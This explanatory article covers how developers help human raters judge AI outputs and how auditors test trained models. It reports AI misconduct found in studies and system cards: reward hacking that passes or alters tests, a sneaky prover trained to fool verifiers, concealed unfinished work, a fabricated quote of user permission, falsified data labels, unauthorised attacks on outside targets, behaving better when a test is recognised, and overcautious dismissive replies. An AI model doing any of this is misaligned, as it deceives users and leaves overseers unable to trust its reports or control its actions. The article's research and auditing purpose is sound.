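Style control moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. Some of its appeal may have come from features that style control didn't adjust for, such as its emojis. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension that also adjusts for the number of emojis and how positive the text sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

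These corrections rely on ordinary votes, in which style and content vary together. If thorough answers are both longer and better, style control can mistake some of their quality for an effect of length and remove it from the score. Arena acknowledges the same weakness in its correction for tone, since good answers may also tend to sound more positive. The corrections also don't account for whether an answer is true. If two answers have the same length, format and tone, a vote for the one with the more convincing mistake still counts in full.

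## Giving raters better means of judging

Most of the raters described so far judged alone, using whatever they could find out in a few minutes. Developers can help raters by pointing out possible faults, asking smaller questions or letting them wait for the outcome before judging. They can also train models to give answers that are easier to check, or replace the rater's judgement with a test where one exists. Most of these remedies help a person judge better, whereas rubrics and AI graders replace the rater, and modelling a rater's beliefs corrects judgements already made. The remedies are meant to lower *f*, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, without lowering *t*, the share of correct answers they approve.

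### AI critics

A *critic* is a model that reads a task and an answer and lists what it finds wrong. The rater then decides which points are valid. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI built one for summaries of a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written critiques, then asked contractors to find flaws in new summaries, alone or with eight suggestions from the critic.

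Contractors with the critic found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether contractors were simply accepting whatever the critic suggested, the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The critic therefore helped people find real flaws, though they still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

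*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to programs with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained by RLHF to write critiques. A bad critique can convince raters, just as a bad answer can. To reduce this risk, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

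CriticGPT caught many more of these inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic had already picked out the suspicious answers, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that ordinary training data contains many faults that a single rater misses.

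The main weakness is that critics invent faults. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone and invented fewer bugs than the model alone. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, so McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest total of

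preference model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours completeness over accuracy. The researchers did not know which balance was best for training, because they never trained a policy on the assisted judgements. They also warned that a critic may remove some human biases and add consistent ones of its own.

A model's failure to criticise an answer is weak evidence that the answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can detect that an answer is flawed without explaining the flaw. On their summarising task, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster than the difficulty grew. This encouraging trend was less clear on the other tasks.

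### Showing evidence without a verdict

Help can also make raters less careful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

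People were still better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers tested ways to help them with those by showing different groups different parts of the assistant's work. Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved average accuracy, from about 69% to 73%.

Seeing the assistant's verdict and reasoning helped raters more than quotations alone when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and made no detectable difference when it was wrong (64.0% with quotations, 61.5% without). The researchers then used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotations otherwise. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than either the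 AI or the raters alone.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice and scored 82.7% unaided on the full set, the quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences. The full output, which included verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing an assistant against unaided raters as the raters improve.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the idea that refuting a lie should be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer. In many experiments, the researchers assign that answer, so the consultant sometimes has to defend a wrong one.

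Several early experiments used stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The best known, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. However, the advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the story themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters supplying quotations. If so, debate would help raters who lack the material more than raters who have all of it and still miss the error.

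More recent experiments with people are moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

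Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a consultant's case made no detectable difference, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. However, the debate judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. Combining several judges by majority vote worked better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

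### Where debate gives no benefit

A debate exposes an error only if the critic can find it and the judge recognises that the objection is sound. Elasky and colleagues tested both conditions on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the second model helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

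In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked less of the work once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise its objections instead of verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both problems before paying for debates. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate with their human raters and found no improvement over working unaided.

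The way an argument is presented can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or an early framing meant to shape how readers saw the later evidence. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary debates, and the sample was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

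In that experiment, both debaters could use the tricks, whether they were accusing the guilty suspect or the innocent one, so on average the tricks didn't favour the wrong answer. Training would still reward both debaters for learning the tricks, and could make debates more manipulative without making verdicts more accurate.

### Training a model against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate still helps when models train on the judge's verdicts. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, *r*. In the debate version, the judge also read a short critique of the solution. The solver model also wrote the critiques and received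 a reward of 1 − *r* for them, so it gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| AI judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The critique raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with the known answer. Accuracy then stayed near its peak for many more training steps, whereas without the critique the policy over-optimised and its accuracy fell. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

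This worked only after the researchers limited the critiques to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. But a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a complicated error. Since the judge was a model, the experiment also doesn't establish that people would be equally hard to exploit after long training.

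### Checking an answer in parts

A rater can also judge a long answer in pieces. Jain and colleagues' assistant broke each sentence into factual claims, looked for evidence on each claim, and then judged the sentence as a whole. Raters then get questions small enough to answer carefully, and several people can work on the parts at once.

There is little direct evidence that splitting text into claims helps human raters. Jain and colleagues found that showing people the list of claims did not reliably improve their accuracy on the difficult sentences. However, the list always came with the AI's reasoning about each claim, which could mislead people, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

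Small error rates also add up when an answer has many parts. Suppose an answer consists of 20 true claims, and a rater wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a single rejected claim fails the whole answer, about a third of such answers will fail even though they are correct. The developer can have a second person check every rejection, though this takes more rater time.

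Some faults can't be found by checking each part separately. Paltering misleads through what an answer leaves out, and two correct pieces of a program can fail when they run together. So someone still has to judge how the parts fit together and whether anything is missing.

### Judging after the consequences are known

Advice is easier to judge once its results are known. A developer could ask users to rate a recommendation a month later, but feedback would arrive slowly and many users would never reply. Liang and colleagues avoided this wait by using *hindsight simulation*, the method that improved their shopping assistants. A language model simulates the likely result of the customer's decision before the customer judges the advice.

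This method led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate judgements, both across three kinds of advisory task and in experiments with people, while satisfaction stayed high. The benefit also carried over to some tasks outside the training data. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects develop over many stages, such as choosing a career. The reward is only as good as the simulator's predictions, so a policy could learn to give advice that works only in the simulation.

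Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors but involve luck. Suppose a good plan succeeds 70% of the time and a worse one 50%, and each is tried once. The good plan alone succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of such comparisons, and the worse plan alone succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail. Someone who judged only by results would prefer the worse plan in 30% of the comparisons with a clear winner. These errors are random, so more data reduces them. But waiting for results doesn't help with mistakes that never come to light, such as failing to tell the user about a tax deduction.

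### Training for answers that are easy to check

All these methods help the rater deal with whatever the model writes. Developers can also change the writing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy only for correct answers, its explanations became unconvincing, so a correct answer isn't necessarily one that people can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained for both properties at once, using three models:

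- A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A *helpful prover* earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A *sneaky prover* earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The researchers repeated this training in rounds, so the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check solutions also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the provers had trained only against a small model.

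They also judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Training against a verifier can therefore produce a model that is better at misleading people. The two provers differ in whether they are rewarded for being correct, and the developer must know the right answers during training to give that reward. The method can teach a model to write clearly on problems with known answers, in the hope that it will also do so when the answers are unknown, but a clearly written solution can still be wrong.

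### Replacing judgement with a test

If the developer knows the right answer or can test for it, a rater may be unnecessary. The developer can instead use a verifiable reward, which is typically 1 if the outcome passes a check and 0 if it fails. This suits mathematics problems with known answers, programs with thorough tests, and puzzles whose solutions a computer can confirm. Praise, confidence and length don't affect the check. The verifiable reward also produced the most accurate policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

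However, the check covers only what its designer included. Checking the final answer to a math problem doesn't reveal whether the reasoning was sound. A program's tests cover only a few of its possible inputs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 34 randomly chosen tests all miss it is 0.99³⁴, or 71%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 tests.

Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any program that passes, including one with bugs that the tests don't cover. This is how Wen and colleagues' policy learned to write wrong programs that passed easy tests. An agent with access to the test files can also write code that detects the tests, or change the tests themselves. Developers can hide some tests, protect the files and add tests for newly discovered tricks. CodeContests+, the collection of programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used, adds model-written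 tests to an older benchmark to catch wrong programs that the original tests accepted.

Verifiable rewards can also improve a policy more on the training problems than on new ones, even when they check every answer perfectly. Kenton and colleagues found that this gap was larger with the verifiable reward than with an AI judge.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even an error-free check can encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever *p* is above 0.

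Deducting *c* points for a wrong answer changes this. Answering then earns

p − c × (1 − p)

on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than c / (1 + c). With a deduction of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

| Chance of being right | Average points without a deduction | Average points with a 3-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
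| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" earns 0 in both columns. The right deduction for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer does. If the deduction is too large, the model learns to decline questions it could have answered. The method also requires the model to know roughly how likely it is to be right.

Benchmarks create the same incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited tests such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the established benchmarks score answers. They argue that adding separate tests for made-up facts would achieve little while the leaderboards developers compete on still reward guessing.

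Human approval can also reward guessing. If raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a guess with a 30% chance of being right wins approval 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of the time. Guessing then gets more approval than honestly admitting ignorance, unless raters approve at least 55% of such admissions. They may not, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked refusals down heavily.

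### Reviewing a 400-line code change

Suppose an AI agent adds discount codes to an online shop, changing 400 lines across several files, and a rater has to approve or reject the work. The change has four faults:

- **Crash:** the program stops working when the basket is empty.
- **Permission error:** customers can use codes reserved for staff.
- **Rounding mismatch:** one file rounds prices before the discount and another rounds them after it, so some customers pay a penny more than they were shown.
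- **Misread request:** the shop wanted one discount per customer, but the agent allowed one per order.

A rater working alone might need an hour. CriticGPT's human reviewers took about 50 minutes on programs that were typically short. The times below are rough guesses for this invented case.

| Remedy | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Crash, if a test uses an empty basket | Anything nobody thought to test | Almost none per change, but hours to write the tests |
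| AI critique | Crash and permission error | Misread request, if the instructions were vague | 20 minutes to check the critic's points |
| Debate | Much the same as a critique | Faults the critic can't find or the rater can't follow | 30 minutes |
| Separate review of each file | Crash and permission error | Rounding mismatch | 60 minutes, shared among raters |
| Judgement after a month of use | Crash, and perhaps the rounding and repeated discounts | Permission error, if nobody has exploited it | 10 minutes, but a month late |
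| Agent trained to write checkable code | Nothing by itself, but all four are easier to see | Misread request, if the code is clear but the rater doesn't know what the shop wanted | Perhaps 15 minutes less than an unaided review |

Tests should run before a rater reviews a change, because they can reject a broken one without using the rater's time. But a passing result can make the rater overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail. They often missed defects that passed the checks, yet remained highly confident.

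A critic can help by making silent defects visible. For each fault it reports, it should supply an input that makes the program fail, so the rater can run it rather than take the critic's word. Ruling out an invented bug then takes a minute or two. A full debate is probably not worth the extra ten minutes here, given how little the later rounds added in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. The rater can spend that time on the rounding mismatch, which requires looking across files, and the misread request, which requires comparing the result with what the shop asked for.

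If the tests reject 40 of every 100 changes, the rater has 60 left to review. If the rater spends 20 minutes per change on the critic's points and 25 on the request and the connections between files, the review takes 45 hours, compared with 100 hours for reviewing every change unaided. The developer could use some of the time saved to recheck a sample of approved changes after a month. The policy may already have trained on the mistaken approvals by then, but each fault found can become a new automatic test.

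## Testing a trained model for the gap

Raters may approve a new model's answers more often than the old model's even when the new answers are no more correct. An auditor deciding whether the new model is better therefore needs to measure both approval and correctness. The six steps below are for measuring both and then checking for flattery, false reports and answers tailored to one grader.

### Step 1: set aside tasks with trusted answers

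The auditor needs tasks whose answers don't depend on the raters, such as programming problems with thorough hidden tests or questions that several experts had ample time to settle. Neither the policy nor the preference model can have been trained on these tasks. It is safest to write them after training ends.

If the models answer 95% of questions correctly, 250 responses will include only about 12 wrong ones, too few to estimate how often raters approve mistakes. Tasks that the models get wrong about half the time give much better estimates, but the resulting rates won't apply to everyday use, where most requests are easier.

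The auditor should also check that the new model can't pass a task by cheating, even if the task was checked with older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), gives an example. Some training tasks in which the model operated a computer through the screen presented a login page without supplying a password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic had looked for loopholes using older models that were too weak to find some of them. When it re-examined all its tasks of this type, about half rewarded cheating or left room for it.

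### Step 2: have ordinary raters judge both models blind

Both models answer the same tasks. Raters similar to those whose approval rose then judge the responses under their usual time limits, without knowing which model wrote which. The auditor uses these raters at this step, rather than experts with unlimited time, to find out what ordinary raters miss.

Each rater should judge equal numbers of responses from each model, in random order, so that a lenient rater doesn't favour either one. No rater should see both answers to the same task, since comparing them can reveal a mistake the rater would otherwise miss. Models also have recognisable styles, so the auditor can ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote each response. If they are right much more than half the time, the test wasn't fully blind.

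### Step 3: compare approval, correctness and the false-positive rate

Suppose each model answers 250 tasks once.

| Invented audit | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 125 (50%) | 150 (60%) | +10 points |
| Correct | 125 (50%) | 127 (51%) | +1 point |
| Correct and approved | 100 | 102 | +2 responses |
| Wrong and approved | 25 | 48 | +23 responses |
| False-positive rate | 25/125 = 20% | 48/123 = 39% | +19 points |

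Of the 25 extra approvals, 23 went to wrong answers. The new model appears to be more convincing but hardly more accurate.

Some of this could be luck. For two independent samples of *n* responses each, the standard error of the difference between two percentages near 50% is

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n)

With 250 responses per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 8.8 points. The true rise in approval is therefore probably between 1 and 19 points. If raters liked both models equally, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would occur in about one audit in 40, so the rise is probably real.

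For correctness, the range runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 10, so the auditor can't distinguish the change from zero or rule out a substantial improvement. The clearest result is the 19-point rise in the false-positive rate. This is more than three times the standard error, even though that error is larger, at 5.7 points, because the rate is calculated only from wrong answers.

The false-positive rate can also rise even if the model's wrong answers have not become more convincing. If the new model has learned to answer the easier questions, its remaining mistakes will be on harder ones, where raters miss more errors. An auditor who gives both models the same tasks can avoid this problem by comparing the rates only on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

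The auditor should decide in advance which measure to base the conclusion on. If six independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

### How many responses are enough

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in correctness, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. With independent samples, each model needs

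n = 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400 responses

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. About 2,100 responses per model would shrink the margin of error to 3 points, but an audit of that size would miss a true 3-point change half the time.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. With separate sets of prompts, one model may score higher just because it got easier questions. With shared prompts, only the tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If the new model gains a share *g* of the tasks and loses a share *l*, then

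change in correctness = g − l

standard error ≈ √((g + l) / n)

The earlier formula applies to two unrelated sets of answers that are each right half the time, which would differ on 50% of tasks. Two versions of the same model usually agree more often. If they differ on 15% of tasks, the auditor needs 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% of the earlier number, or about 1,300 prompts.

Pairing also helps in the audit of 250 tasks. Suppose the new model solved 20 tasks that the old one had failed and failed 18 that the old one had solved. The standard error for correctness drops to 2.5 points, and the range narrows to −4 to +6 points. The auditor still can't distinguish the change from zero, but can now rule out a 10-point improvement.

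Collecting several responses to each prompt helps less than adding prompts. Five responses to each of 50 prompts make 250 responses. But if responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.5, the 250 carry only as much information as 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 83, independent responses.

### Step 4: reverse the user's opinion

The auditor now runs each question twice, once with the user leaning towards the right answer and once towards a wrong one.

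| Invented example | Correct when the user is right | Correct when the user is wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Both models average 75%, so overall accuracy doesn't show the change. If every test prompt came from a user who was right, the new model would appear to have improved by 10 points.

Models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so the auditor should also rerun some prompts unchanged. If 12% of answers change in those reruns and 30% change when the opinion in the prompt is reversed, the reversal accounts for roughly 18 percentage points.

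Reversal also works for questions with no answer key. The auditor can describe a quarrel once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were entirely in the right has flattered at least one of them. To test feedback on writing, the auditor can submit the same essay once as the user's work and once as the work of the user's rival, then compare the feedback.

A model can also overcorrect. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. So the test set should include good work and sound plans, to let the auditor also count unjustified criticism.

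### Step 5: compare claims with records

For agents, the auditor lists every checkable claim in the final message, such as which files the agent read and which tests passed, and checks each one against a log the agent can't edit. The auditor should also record how often the agent had a failure to report. Suppose the old model leaves 40 of 100 tasks unfinished and conceals this in 10 of them, while the new model leaves 20 unfinished and also conceals 10. Both mislead the user in 10% of all tasks, but the new model conceals 50% of its unfinished tasks, compared with 25% for the old model.

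Claims about what the user said also need checking. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that in one case the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something. It quoted the user giving permission, but the user had never written those words. An auditor could not have discovered this from a log of commands alone, so the auditor also needs the full conversation.

### Step 6: repeat with a different grader

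If an AI grader supplied the training reward, the auditor should also score both models' responses with a grader that wasn't used in training. If an improvement disappears under the new grader, the trained model probably learned to score well with the old grader rather than to give better responses.

The new grader should ideally come from another developer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the model's evaluators were mostly other Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The auditor can also test the new grader on the tasks from step 1, where the right answers are known. If it also approves more of the new model's mistakes, its higher scores are not evidence of quality.

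Rubric scores also tend to favour longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts scores on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians, subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same for every 500 below. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads the newer GPT-6 Sol by 64.1 to 59.5. After it, GPT-6 Sol leads by 60.8 to 60.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about twice as long.

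### What developers report

Developers run some tests of this kind before a release and publish the results. The GPT figures below come from OpenAI's card, and the Claude figures from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't admit that the search tool is unavailable | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% |
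| Serious misconduct flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 34 flags | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 flags |
| Milder misconduct flagged in the same tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 13.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.5% |
| Honest about false premises in questions | Claude Mythos Preview: 80.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.0% |
| Honest under pressure to lie (the MASK test) | Claude Mythos Preview: 95.4% | Claude Opus 4.5: 95.4% |

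The search test is a simple version of step 5. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the models failed to mention this in their final messages. It first reported a tenfold gap between the two models. It then slightly revised the test and published the figures in the table, which show a nearly fiftyfold gap, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. In a separate test of coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

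For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI took past requests from its own staff and had both models continue from the same point. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, a drop too large to plausibly be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about √(73 + 34), or 10. But these flags mostly concern actions such as deleting data without approval. Overstating confidence or success usually counts as milder misconduct, which still occurs in about one in seven of Astra's tasks. Also, a monitoring model assigned the flags by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct there, so part of the drop could be misconduct that the monitor missed.

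OpenAI also reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about accuracy, but the test can't measure how often a model's mistakes convince people, because it includes only conversations where a user noticed a mistake.

A model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low.

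### Developers testing themselves

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It generally avoided using the same tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in training and in its alignment tests, to keep the tests independent. OpenAI says that after training had finished, it built two of its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions, but it doesn't say this about its two deception tests.

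These precautions make it less likely that a model has simply learned the test, but the developer still has an interest in a good result and controls what to test and publish. Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of its alignment findings with internal discussions. Its review described the draft as accurate but listed omissions, which Anthropic published along with its reply. Publishing them was unusually open, though the reviewer was another Claude model.

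Outside testers can try scenarios that the developer didn't. In a set of very difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI had planted a tempting target outside the assigned task, and Astra never attacked it. The UK's AI Security Institute then simulated similar exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Zero cases in one test don't show that a model will behave well in another. Even within a single test, zero cases in *n* independent runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 runs.

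A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

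### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

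After its tests missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. Its decision on GPT-6.1 fits that promise. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* gives test figures, so readers can't judge how much worse the model was.

Nobody has shown that training on approval caused the problem, and OpenAI still plans to investigate, according to Digital Trends. Graders that see only an agent's final message could have rewarded false claims of success. But the model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Training that rewards persistence could teach a model to push past its limits even if no rater ever judged its work. This would explain the unauthorised actions more easily than the inaccurate reports. To separate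 the two explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of the same starting model, one without the approval-based rewards, and put both through the same audit.
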